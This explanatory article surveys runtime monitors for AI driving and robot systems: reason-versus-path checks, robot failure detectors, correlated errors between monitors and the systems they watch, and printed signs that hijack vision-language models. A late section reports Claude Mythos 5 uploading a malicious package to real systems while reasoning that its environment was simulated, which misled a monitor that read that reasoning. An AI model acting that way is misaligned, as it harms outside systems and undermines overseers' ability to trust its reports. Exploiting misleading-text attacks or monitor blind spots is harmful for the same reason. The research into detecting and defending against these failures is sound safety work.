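Label matching was very weak. A monitor that raised an alarm every time would have scored 0.41. Training may partly explain this, because a reward based on a similar rule would discourage only the mismatches that the rule can detect.

Lane position helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, did better with it than the much stronger Opus 5.5 did without it. Some of the gain may come from the instructions and worked examples, which Yu and colleagues also adapted for the third monitor.

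Some of the remaining errors came from reading the sentence too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had no data about other vehicles. When the reason was to keep a distance from a slow vehicle ahead, Qwen rejected a mild acceleration from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second, although it had no measurement of the gap.

Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second, which is too fast for most of the judges. With lane position, DeepSeek took a median of 3.75 seconds and Qwen took 30.5 seconds, long after the 6.4-second path would have ended. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised the most false alarms of the four. Yu and colleagues don't report how long Opus, the most accurate judge, took.

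In a test using Qwen on the 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, waiting for two alarms in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

### How often a mismatch is dangerous

The annotators separately judged whether each path was safe. For the 100 reliable reasons, the results were:

| | Path matches reason | Path does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 72 | 19 | 91 |
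| Unsafe path | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Seven of the nine unsafe paths were inconsistent with their stated reasons, so a mismatch is a useful warning. But only 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, so even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would raise 19 false alarms about danger. For example, the car may be safe when the stated reason is to change lanes but the path stays in the lane.

With lane position, the monitor caught the same seven of the nine unsafe paths whichever judge it used, and raised between 18 and 38 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. Two simpler safety monitors that ignored the reasons did worse. One, which looks for unfamiliar camera images, caught at most three unsafe paths. The other, which checks for road users within about two seconds' travel, caught four and raised 33 false alarms. Better safety monitors exist, but some need data that AlpaSim doesn't provide.

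Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 9 runs from about 40% to 97%. Yu and colleagues therefore searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 more unsafe paths with reliable reasons, ten of which were inconsistent with those reasons. The monitor with lane position flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and the one with raw coordinates 7 to 9, so lane position no longer had a clear advantage. Because this set contained no safe paths, it can't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in such scenes.

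These results all come from one model in one simulator. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that also generates reasons, but Yu and colleagues did not test it.

### Do the written reasons drive the car?

A mismatch between a model's stated reason and its planned path can be a useful warning even if the reason didn't influence the path. But anyone who reads the reason as an explanation needs to know whether it did. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual data, without using the text to plan the trajectory.

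*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. One way to test faithfulness is to change the stated reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the planned path changes to fit.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 driving examples, then replaced the decision in the written reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without images or reasons scored 92.92. It still received the car's speed, past positions and destination as text, which was apparently enough to extrapolate a good path. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a "byproduct" of training and did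 not cause the plan.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons given by two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, in the CARLA simulator. Alpamayo's planned path responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, while a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

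ORION's planned path responded to the text but not to its meaning. One of its own reasons for braking shortened the path, and shuffling the words barely changed this effect. Repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled it. Yet ORION's actions generally agreed with its stated intentions more often than Alpamayo's did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the images, which influenced both the actions and the stated intentions independently. Frequent agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model acts on its stated reasons.

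Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning, but they consider the link weak. They used recordings of real drives and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. If D is the average distance between two paths, then

effect of meaning = D(edited, original) − D(reworded, original)

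Changing the meaning moved the path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres, or 14% to 19% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The effect looks small in this comparison because losing all the cameras is an extreme change. The edit with the largest effect moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could determine whether a car clears an obstacle. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe their measurements as upper bounds, because Alpamayo had trained on real images and probably relied more on text in an unfamiliar simulator.

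Manalu and colleagues also report that when Alpamayo's reason specified left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases. They judged the side from the sideways position of the path's last point and don't mention correcting for bends in the road. By that measure, the left nudge around the trash bin would count as a contradiction, so the result is weak evidence that Alpamayo's paths don't follow its stated directions.

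Two other studies used the Alpamayo models without editing their stated reasons. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to the camera images given to the earlier model, Alpamayo R1. When the stated reason changed, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. A changed reason might work as an alarm, but their test needed a clean copy of each image to compare against, which a car in fog wouldn't have. They also point out that the link is a correlation, since poor images could affect the reason and the path separately.

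Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Its planned paths often became more accurate even when its stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

Together, these studies suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons partly influence its planned paths. They don't justify treating any particular reason as a full explanation of why the car moved.

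### When the path follows a bad reason

Suppose the stated reason is "keep going because the road is clear" and the planned path continues straight ahead. The reason and the path are consistent even if a pedestrian is standing in the lane. The judge receives the reason and the path but no images, so it cannot detect the pedestrian.

Nguyen and colleagues created this situation in CARLA by repeatedly giving Alpamayo 1.5 a false reason, that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false reason had no effect, apparently because the obstacle was so prominent in the images. Without the false reason, the car stopped every time. Four trials per condition in an unfamiliar simulator can't show how often this would happen on a road, but they show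 that a path can match the stated reason and still cause a collision.

A stronger link between reasons and paths would make this problem worse. The monitor would have fewer mismatches to find, and more of the remaining errors would come from bad reasons that the car carried out correctly. The 150 pairs already show signs of this problem. Annotators judged 17 paths unsafe, and 8 of those accompanied the 50 unreliable reasons, on which Yu and colleagues did not test the monitors.

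A working system would therefore have to check the reason against the scene before using it to judge the path. Yu and colleagues did this by hand. Foutter and colleagues trained a model, Pinocchio, to do something similar automatically. It checks whether the driving model's description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the decision and the path follow from the justification. They have used it to reward a driving model during training, but not to monitor a moving car.

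Pinocchio could reject the claim that the road is clear if it detected the pedestrian. It still couldn't prove that a stated reason was faithful, because a model can choose its path on some other basis and then generate a justification that passes every check.

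## Robot arms: detecting erratic motion and lack of progress

The models that control robot arms often output movements without a written reason that a monitor could check. The monitor can still compare each plan with the previous one. If an arm reaching for a cup plans to pass a bottle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, something is probably wrong, even if each plan would work on its own.

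This comparison won't catch an arm that smoothly puts the cup on the wrong shelf. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) therefore divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, successive plans contradict one another. In a task progression failure, the plans agree but don't complete the task, for example because the arm stalls. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each.

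### Measuring how far plans disagree

The arms in the tests use diffusion policies, programs that learn from demonstrations and generate each plan by starting with random numbers and gradually removing the noise. A policy can therefore produce many different plans for the same situation. In most of the tests, a plan covers 16 steps, but the arm carries out only the first four before the policy makes a new one. The last 12 steps of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one.

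Two individual plans can differ harmlessly. If both sides of an obstacle are clear, one plan may go left and the next right by chance. Sentinel therefore generates 32 or 256 plans each time, depending on the task, and compares the whole sets. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy. If a and a′ are the overlapping parts of two old plans, and b and b′ those of two new plans, the disagreement is

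D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / β)

The similarity k is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that β controls. Suppose k is 1 for two plans that pass the obstacle on the same side and 0 for two that pass on opposite sides:

| Old plans | New plans | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
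| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

The complete reversal in the last row gets the highest score. The middle row also adds to the score, even though the policy may simply have settled on one side.

The spread of the plans, a simpler measure of uncertainty, is much less useful because a policy that is working well may have several good options. In one test, spread caught 26% of failures, while disagreement caught 99%.

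### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sentinel adds up the disagreement after each new plan and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold γ:

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ > γ

Engineers set γ using the final totals from a set of successful runs. With 50 runs and a target of at most 5% false alarms, the formula sets γ to the 49th smallest total. Since D is never negative, the total never falls, so a run that ends below γ was below it throughout.

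If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of recorded runs. This guarantee doesn't apply under new conditions, and it doesn't set a minimum for recall. It also requires enough recorded runs. Agia and colleagues had only 10 for a real arm, and the lowest false-alarm rate that 10 runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

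### Asking whether the task is advancing

The second detector gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes questions about the video, answers them, and concludes "ok" or "failure". The elapsed time matters because a half-closed box may be fine after 10 seconds but not after 23.

GPT-4o also needs the video. When it received only the latest image, it classified every successful box-closing run as a failure, compared with 9% of them when it received video.

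Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. The two run in parallel, so the video model can catch failures that cause no disagreement. If the video model ran only when the fast detector triggered it, Sentinel would miss those failures.

### What each detector caught

In simulation, two robot arms had to close a box with three lids within 24 seconds, or cover an object with a cloth within 13. A real arm had to push a chair under a table. To cause failures, the researchers changed the size of the box and put the object or chair in unfamiliar positions. Each cell below gives the share of failed runs caught, followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm:

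| Test | Plan disagreement | Video model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, mainly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Box, mainly lack of progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Cloth, mainly lack of progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Chair, real arm | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

The cloth test shows most clearly why one detector isn't enough. The arms usually failed by moving smoothly but letting go of the cloth too early, and plan disagreement missed almost all of these failures. The chair test had only 10 failed and 10 successful runs, so the difference between 90% and 100% is a single run.

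In the second box test, the disagreement detector missed 35% of failures and the video model missed 12%. If those misses were independent, the two together would catch 1 − 0.35 × 0.12, or about 96%. The researchers found the same rate, so the two detectors do seem to tend to miss different failures.

The choice of video model had a large effect. In the cloth test, GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs, so the table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a majority vote over three prompts. In the first box test, Claude raised false alarms on 65% of successful runs and GPT-4o on 9%. Using either model for both tasks would have given much worse results than those in the table.

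As with the road monitors, most alarms would be false if failures were rare. If 1 run in 100 failed, about 7% of the combined monitor's alarms would be real at the rates in the first row.

### An alarm near the end of the run

With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the disagreement detector flagged erratic failures after 14.7 seconds on average, and GPT-4o after 21.0 of the 24 seconds. For the chair, the averages were 9.8 seconds for the disagreement detector, 12.9 for GPT-4o and 9.6 for the two combined.

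GPT-4o also took an average of 14 seconds to reply. The researchers tested the detectors on recorded runs, and the alarm times don't appear to include this delay. If the delay were added, many of the box alarms would have come after the run ended.

Agia and colleagues argue that a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response. That is true when an arm has stalled, but not when it smoothly carries a glass past the edge of a table and lets go.

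### Faster detectors for larger models

Many newer arms use vision-language-action models, which are too large to generate hundreds of plans at every step. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares just one old plan with one new one. It divides the difference by how much the arm is moving, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also averages the result over time, since a policy that is working well sometimes changes its plan.

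Using only the plan that the arm was following did better than comparing sets of 32 plans on nearly all of the researchers' real tasks. They suggest that this avoids penalising a policy for settling on one option. *ActProbe* (2026) also uses single plans, and trains a small network on the differences between them and the size of the movements.

VLA-FAIL adds a second detector, which measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. This detector is better than the first at catching an arm that keeps repeating the same failed grasp. Together, the two add only 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan.

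Combining detectors can also give worse results than using the best one alone. On a kitchen task, Seligmann and colleagues scored each detector by its precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. Plan disagreement scored 0.99 and the feature detector 0.62, but the combination scored 0.74. The combination raises an alarm whenever either detector does, so a poor detector adds its false alarms to those of a good one.

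### Reading internal features on unseen tasks

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that computes a failure score from a model's internal features. The detector is a small network trained on features from successful and failed runs. In some simulated tests, features from failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that the detector might work on tasks it was not trained on.

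On a real arm, it did so only partly. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 87% of the time on tasks from the training set, but 64% of the time on new tasks, where chance is 50%. Single-plan disagreement scored the failed run higher 38% of the time on the new tasks, which is worse than chance. Unlike the models in VLA-FAIL, the arm's model had no extra training on these tasks, which may partly explain why disagreement did so badly.

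In one simulated test, SAFE predicted 40% of failures after the first time step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult starting situation rather than an error in the movement.

SAFE's training treats a whole run as a failure even if most of it went well, such as when an arm picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when putting it in a bowl. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train the network to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than any moment of a successful one. They also train it to give higher scores after the sharpest rise than before it.

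They compared the detectors on unseen tasks, using balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity:

| Model and tasks | Plan disagreement | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 62% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 49% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, simulated (VLABench) | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | Not tested | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | Not tested | 88% | 97% |

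Plan disagreement was at a disadvantage here. The other two detectors learned from failed runs, which plan disagreement doesn't need, and Park and colleagues generated only 10 plans per step for it. OpenVLA plans one step at a time, so its plans don't overlap, and the researchers had to compare neighbouring steps instead.

New tasks also weaken the guarantee on false alarms. SAFE sets its threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks, and its false alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five sets of unseen tasks.

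### Judging progress and consequences

Park and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a progress monitor. It had a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, compared with 84% and a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. But they counted a run as a failure if the model output "failure" even once, which penalises a model that is queried many times.

A broader test suggests the video model is still a weak part of such a monitor. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could tell whether a finished attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. The models did well when the result depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts.

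When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the important area improved the best model by about two percentage points. A progress monitor also has to judge unfinished attempts, which is probably harder.

*RAFAIL* (2026) avoids the delay by using the vision-language model only before monitoring begins. The model labels recordings of successful runs with the task's progress and the object relationships that matter at each stage. Smaller networks trained on these labels do the monitoring.

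Another approach is to predict the result of a plan. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise failure in the current camera images and another to predict how the planned movement will change the situation. Either can raise an alarm, so the monitor can reject a smooth but harmful movement before the arm makes it, if it has learned to recognise the result as a failure.

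With OpenVLA, ReAP first raised an alarm on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for SAFE, counting a missed failure as 100%. ReAP's two networks averaged 45% and 41% when used separately. With π0, ReAP detected failures no earlier and no more accurately than SAFE.

### Failures that both detectors miss

Sentinel's combined detector catches failures that plan disagreement alone misses, mainly smooth ones such as the dropped cloth. It also catches hard-to-see erratic failures that the video model alone misses, and detects others sooner than that model does. In all three simulated tests, however, the combination raised more false alarms than either detector alone.

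Both detectors can miss a smooth failure that looks like a success. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that seems closed but never touches the object. If the policy continues as though the step had worked, its plans may remain fully consistent, and the video model may not detect the gap. A touch or force sensor would probably provide better evidence than further analysis of the same video.

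Sentinel's tests also leave out damage. A run counts as a success if the arm completes the task, so an arm that closes a box but bends the lid still succeeds, and an alert about its rough movement counts as a false alarm. Agia and colleagues removed runs with unacceptable behaviour from the set used to choose the threshold, but labelled the test runs only by whether the arm finished the task.

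## When the monitor and the system it watches fail together

Suppose a driving system errs in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. Then 1 decision in 10,000 is an error that gets through. If the monitor misses 70% because it shares the system's weaknesses, 7 in 10,000 get through, and the monitor has removed less than a third of the risk. In general,

P(undetected error) = P(system errs) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the system errs)

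The second factor has to come from the errors that this particular system makes. Recall on other errors can be badly misleading, even if the monitor and the system have no parts in common. Suppose a tenth of all driving takes place in fog. The system errs in 1 of 100 decisions in fog and never in clear weather, which is 1 in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses 70% of errors in fog and 3.3% in clear weather. If engineers test the monitor with artificial errors spread evenly over all their recordings, it will miss

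0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 3.3% ≈ 10%

If all of a vision network's real errors happen in fog, a monitor that misses 70% of errors in fog will miss 70% of them on the road. Gilpin's test on nuScenes spread its artificial errors at random, so its recall of 96.6% may overstate the share of a real vision network's errors that the monitor would catch.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming as a way to avoid shared errors. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

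Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and to output 241 yes-or-no results along the way. The students worked alone and were not supposed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

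Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to the software-engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One pair shows what this could mean for a monitor. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936. With independent failures, the expected overlap would be

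323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3

The actual overlap was 323. An engineer who used version 20 to check version 8 might not have caught a single error.

Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. But the programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. In a later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that some of the faults behind joint failures were in unrelated parts of the programs. The same unusual input could expose both faults.

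### The critics' objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students at UCLA. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA study had not tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested this and also found that failures were not independent.

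Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that is more relevant to monitors. He argued that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if most of them make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, their disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. That is a good answer for a program that must always produce a result, but a monitor only has to raise an alarm, so disagreement is enough if a safe fallback exists. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs disagreed.

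The number of joint failures therefore overstates how many errors a comparison would miss, though probably not by much. When Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome was the same, which suggests programs that failed together usually got the same results wrong.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, and warned that their result came from one small problem.

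### The same test for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 were expected.

Many of these failures had the same cause. The programs had to determine whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, even though a small one would hold them all. Using a different company's coding tool often didn't help. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same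 inputs.

Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but not those that several programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model made more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

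Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly, which is how most of the judges in earlier sections work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance.

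Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and raises an alarm when its answer differs from the system's. If the monitor is wrong on half of the questions the system gets wrong, and its wrong answer matches the system's 60% of the time, it will miss 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the system's errors. If it chose its wrong answers at random, it would miss about 17%.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A stronger judge will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the system's. Judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct. The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers. Their questions came from an academic test, so the figures may differ for road scenes.

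A monitor can share a weakness with the system it watches even when the two are different kinds of model. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested conventional lane detectors and vision-language driving models on road scenes with misleading visual features, and both kinds performed significantly worse.

### Signs that mislead the model

Fog and difficult geometry cause joint failures by accident, but a person can also cause them deliberately. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied printed signs designed to mislead vision-language models that control vehicles and drones. In a test with a small robotic car, another vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the unsafe command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign and in about 90% with a misleading one. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the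 rate rose from 17% to around half.

In a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs until researchers added a misleading sign. It then chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 95.5% for drones tracking an object and 81.8% for driving decisions.

In one example from the robotic car, GPT-4o cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed, even though its answer had already listed a collision as a possible result of moving forward.

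These studies tested models that choose actions, not monitors. But a monitor that gives the same camera image to a similar model could make the same mistake, because the sign would be in its input too. This is a particular risk for designs such as the semantic observer of Runwal and colleagues, which relies on a vision-language model's judgement of the scene. A monitor that compares a driving model's stated reason with its path would also miss the error if the reason and the path both followed the sign.

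### How far the defences helped

A vehicle can't ignore all text, because it needs to obey signs such as "Road closed". *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. In one set of image-editing tests, a simple filter blocked every misleading instruction but also every helpful one.

Their defence separates reading the text in an image from judging it. The first model call lists any text or symbols, the second checks whether they are a legitimate constraint, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, misleading text succeeded in about 3% of cases or fewer, and most of the models followed at least 90% of the helpful text.

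The improvement against misleading text was smaller than that figure suggests. In the comparison across all seven models, misleading text succeeded in at most 11.5% of cases even without the defence, far less often than the signs in the CHAI study. The defence made a much larger difference to helpful text, which most of the models had ignored without it. Chang and colleagues tested driving and drone landing only with individual examples. In one, the defence rejected a copy of a CHAI landing sign, which is encouraging but doesn't give a success rate. The defence's three model calls in a row may also be too slow for a moving car.

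*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a different test. A program replaces text that seems likely to affect the model's answer with irrelevant text, in two different ways, and checks whether the resulting answers agree. It corrected the answer in 68% to 75% of the cases where misleading text had made it wrong, and did harm in about 1% of cases or fewer. On a road, however, the text most likely to affect the answer may be a real warning.

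Burbano and colleagues expect that using filters, or accepting instructions only from trusted sources, will work only in very restricted settings. A car on a public street, for example, may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that the machine must instead use its surroundings and task to decide whether an instruction is appropriate.

### Can a reasonableness monitor reveal an intrusion?

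Gilpin's thesis suggests that monitors could reduce the harm from intrusions by continually checking whether the communication between a machine's parts is reasonable and fits earlier data. Gilpin presents this as a future application and does not test it.

The idea makes sense if an attacker takes over one part and makes it send strange messages. For example, a monitor could detect a brake controller that starts sending commands it has never sent before.

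A misleading sign can cause an error without disrupting any of this communication. The camera works, the model reads the words correctly, and the planner receives an ordinary command to proceed. To find the error, the monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the sign, such as a distance measurement showing that the way is blocked. Gilpin's system-wide design could use such a measurement because it compares reports from several components. The claim therefore holds for attacks that leave other evidence intact, but not for every attack that produces reasonable-looking messages.

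### A false premise passed on to the monitor

A monitor can also adopt a false belief from the system it watches. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

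In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have caught all of them except this one, where the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

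The researchers also gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of the model's actions, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. They had the same training as the original, so they did better because of the difference in what they read. This suggests that a monitor should judge the raw evidence before it reads the system's explanation.

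The false premise doesn't fully explain what the model did. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. The September assessment also attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the record to make the signs of a real environment clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that checks only whether the actions follow from the stated belief would have missed this too.

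### Making shared failures less likely

The most direct remedy for a misleading image is a different kind of sensor, because words on a sign don't change the distance that a radar or lidar measures. But that measurement has to reach the monitor separately. If one program first combines all the sensor data into a single label, an error in that program will affect everything downstream, including the monitor. Two sensors can also share a physical weakness, such as a mounting that shakes them both. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

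A different source of knowledge helps if its mistakes are different. ConceptNet's false link between food and animals has no effect on a camera network that doesn't use ConceptNet, but it could mislead two monitors that both do. The studies of shared errors show that using language models from different companies only partly solves the problem. Hand-written rules are probably more independent of a driving model than another language model is, but their writers can overlook the same rare situation as the people who choose the training data.

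Simple physical checks avoid the problem of interpretation. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

vt + v² / 2a

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. If a range sensor detects a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead in the car's path, the check can reject any command to proceed, whatever is written on a sign. The check would have suited the blocked robotic car. But it can't make a car wait for a school bus in the next lane, so it can only supplement a monitor that interprets the scene.

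Knight and Leveson suggest that software engineers should also do what hardware designers do, which is to look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than rely on chance to make failures different. Engineers building a driving monitor could start by listing everything it shares with the driving system, including cameras, maps, training data, instructions and assumptions.

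### Measuring joint failures

Engineers can also count how often the monitor and the system fail together. If the system is wrong on F₁ of T test cases and the monitor on F₂, the number of joint failures expected by chance, which Nogueira and colleagues use as their baseline, is

F₁ × F₂ / T

Suppose a monitor labels 100,000 scenes on its own and gets 10,000 wrong, while the system gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong on about 10 scenes. If both are actually wrong on 70, the monitor misses 70% of the system's errors, even though it is right 90% of the time overall. Nogueira and colleagues count ordinary and extreme cases separately, so that a few difficult cases don't dominate the result. Engineers could do the same for a car by counting errors in fog, darkness and roadworks separately, to find where the monitor needs another source of evidence.

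Measuring how often the monitor misses the system's errors takes a lot of data. If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, engineers need about 50,000 decisions with known correct answers to collect 50 errors. If the monitor misses 5 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%. Planted errors would be easier to collect, but they may not be the ones the system makes.

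Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems. Knight and Leveson describe the usual target for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of testing on a single system.
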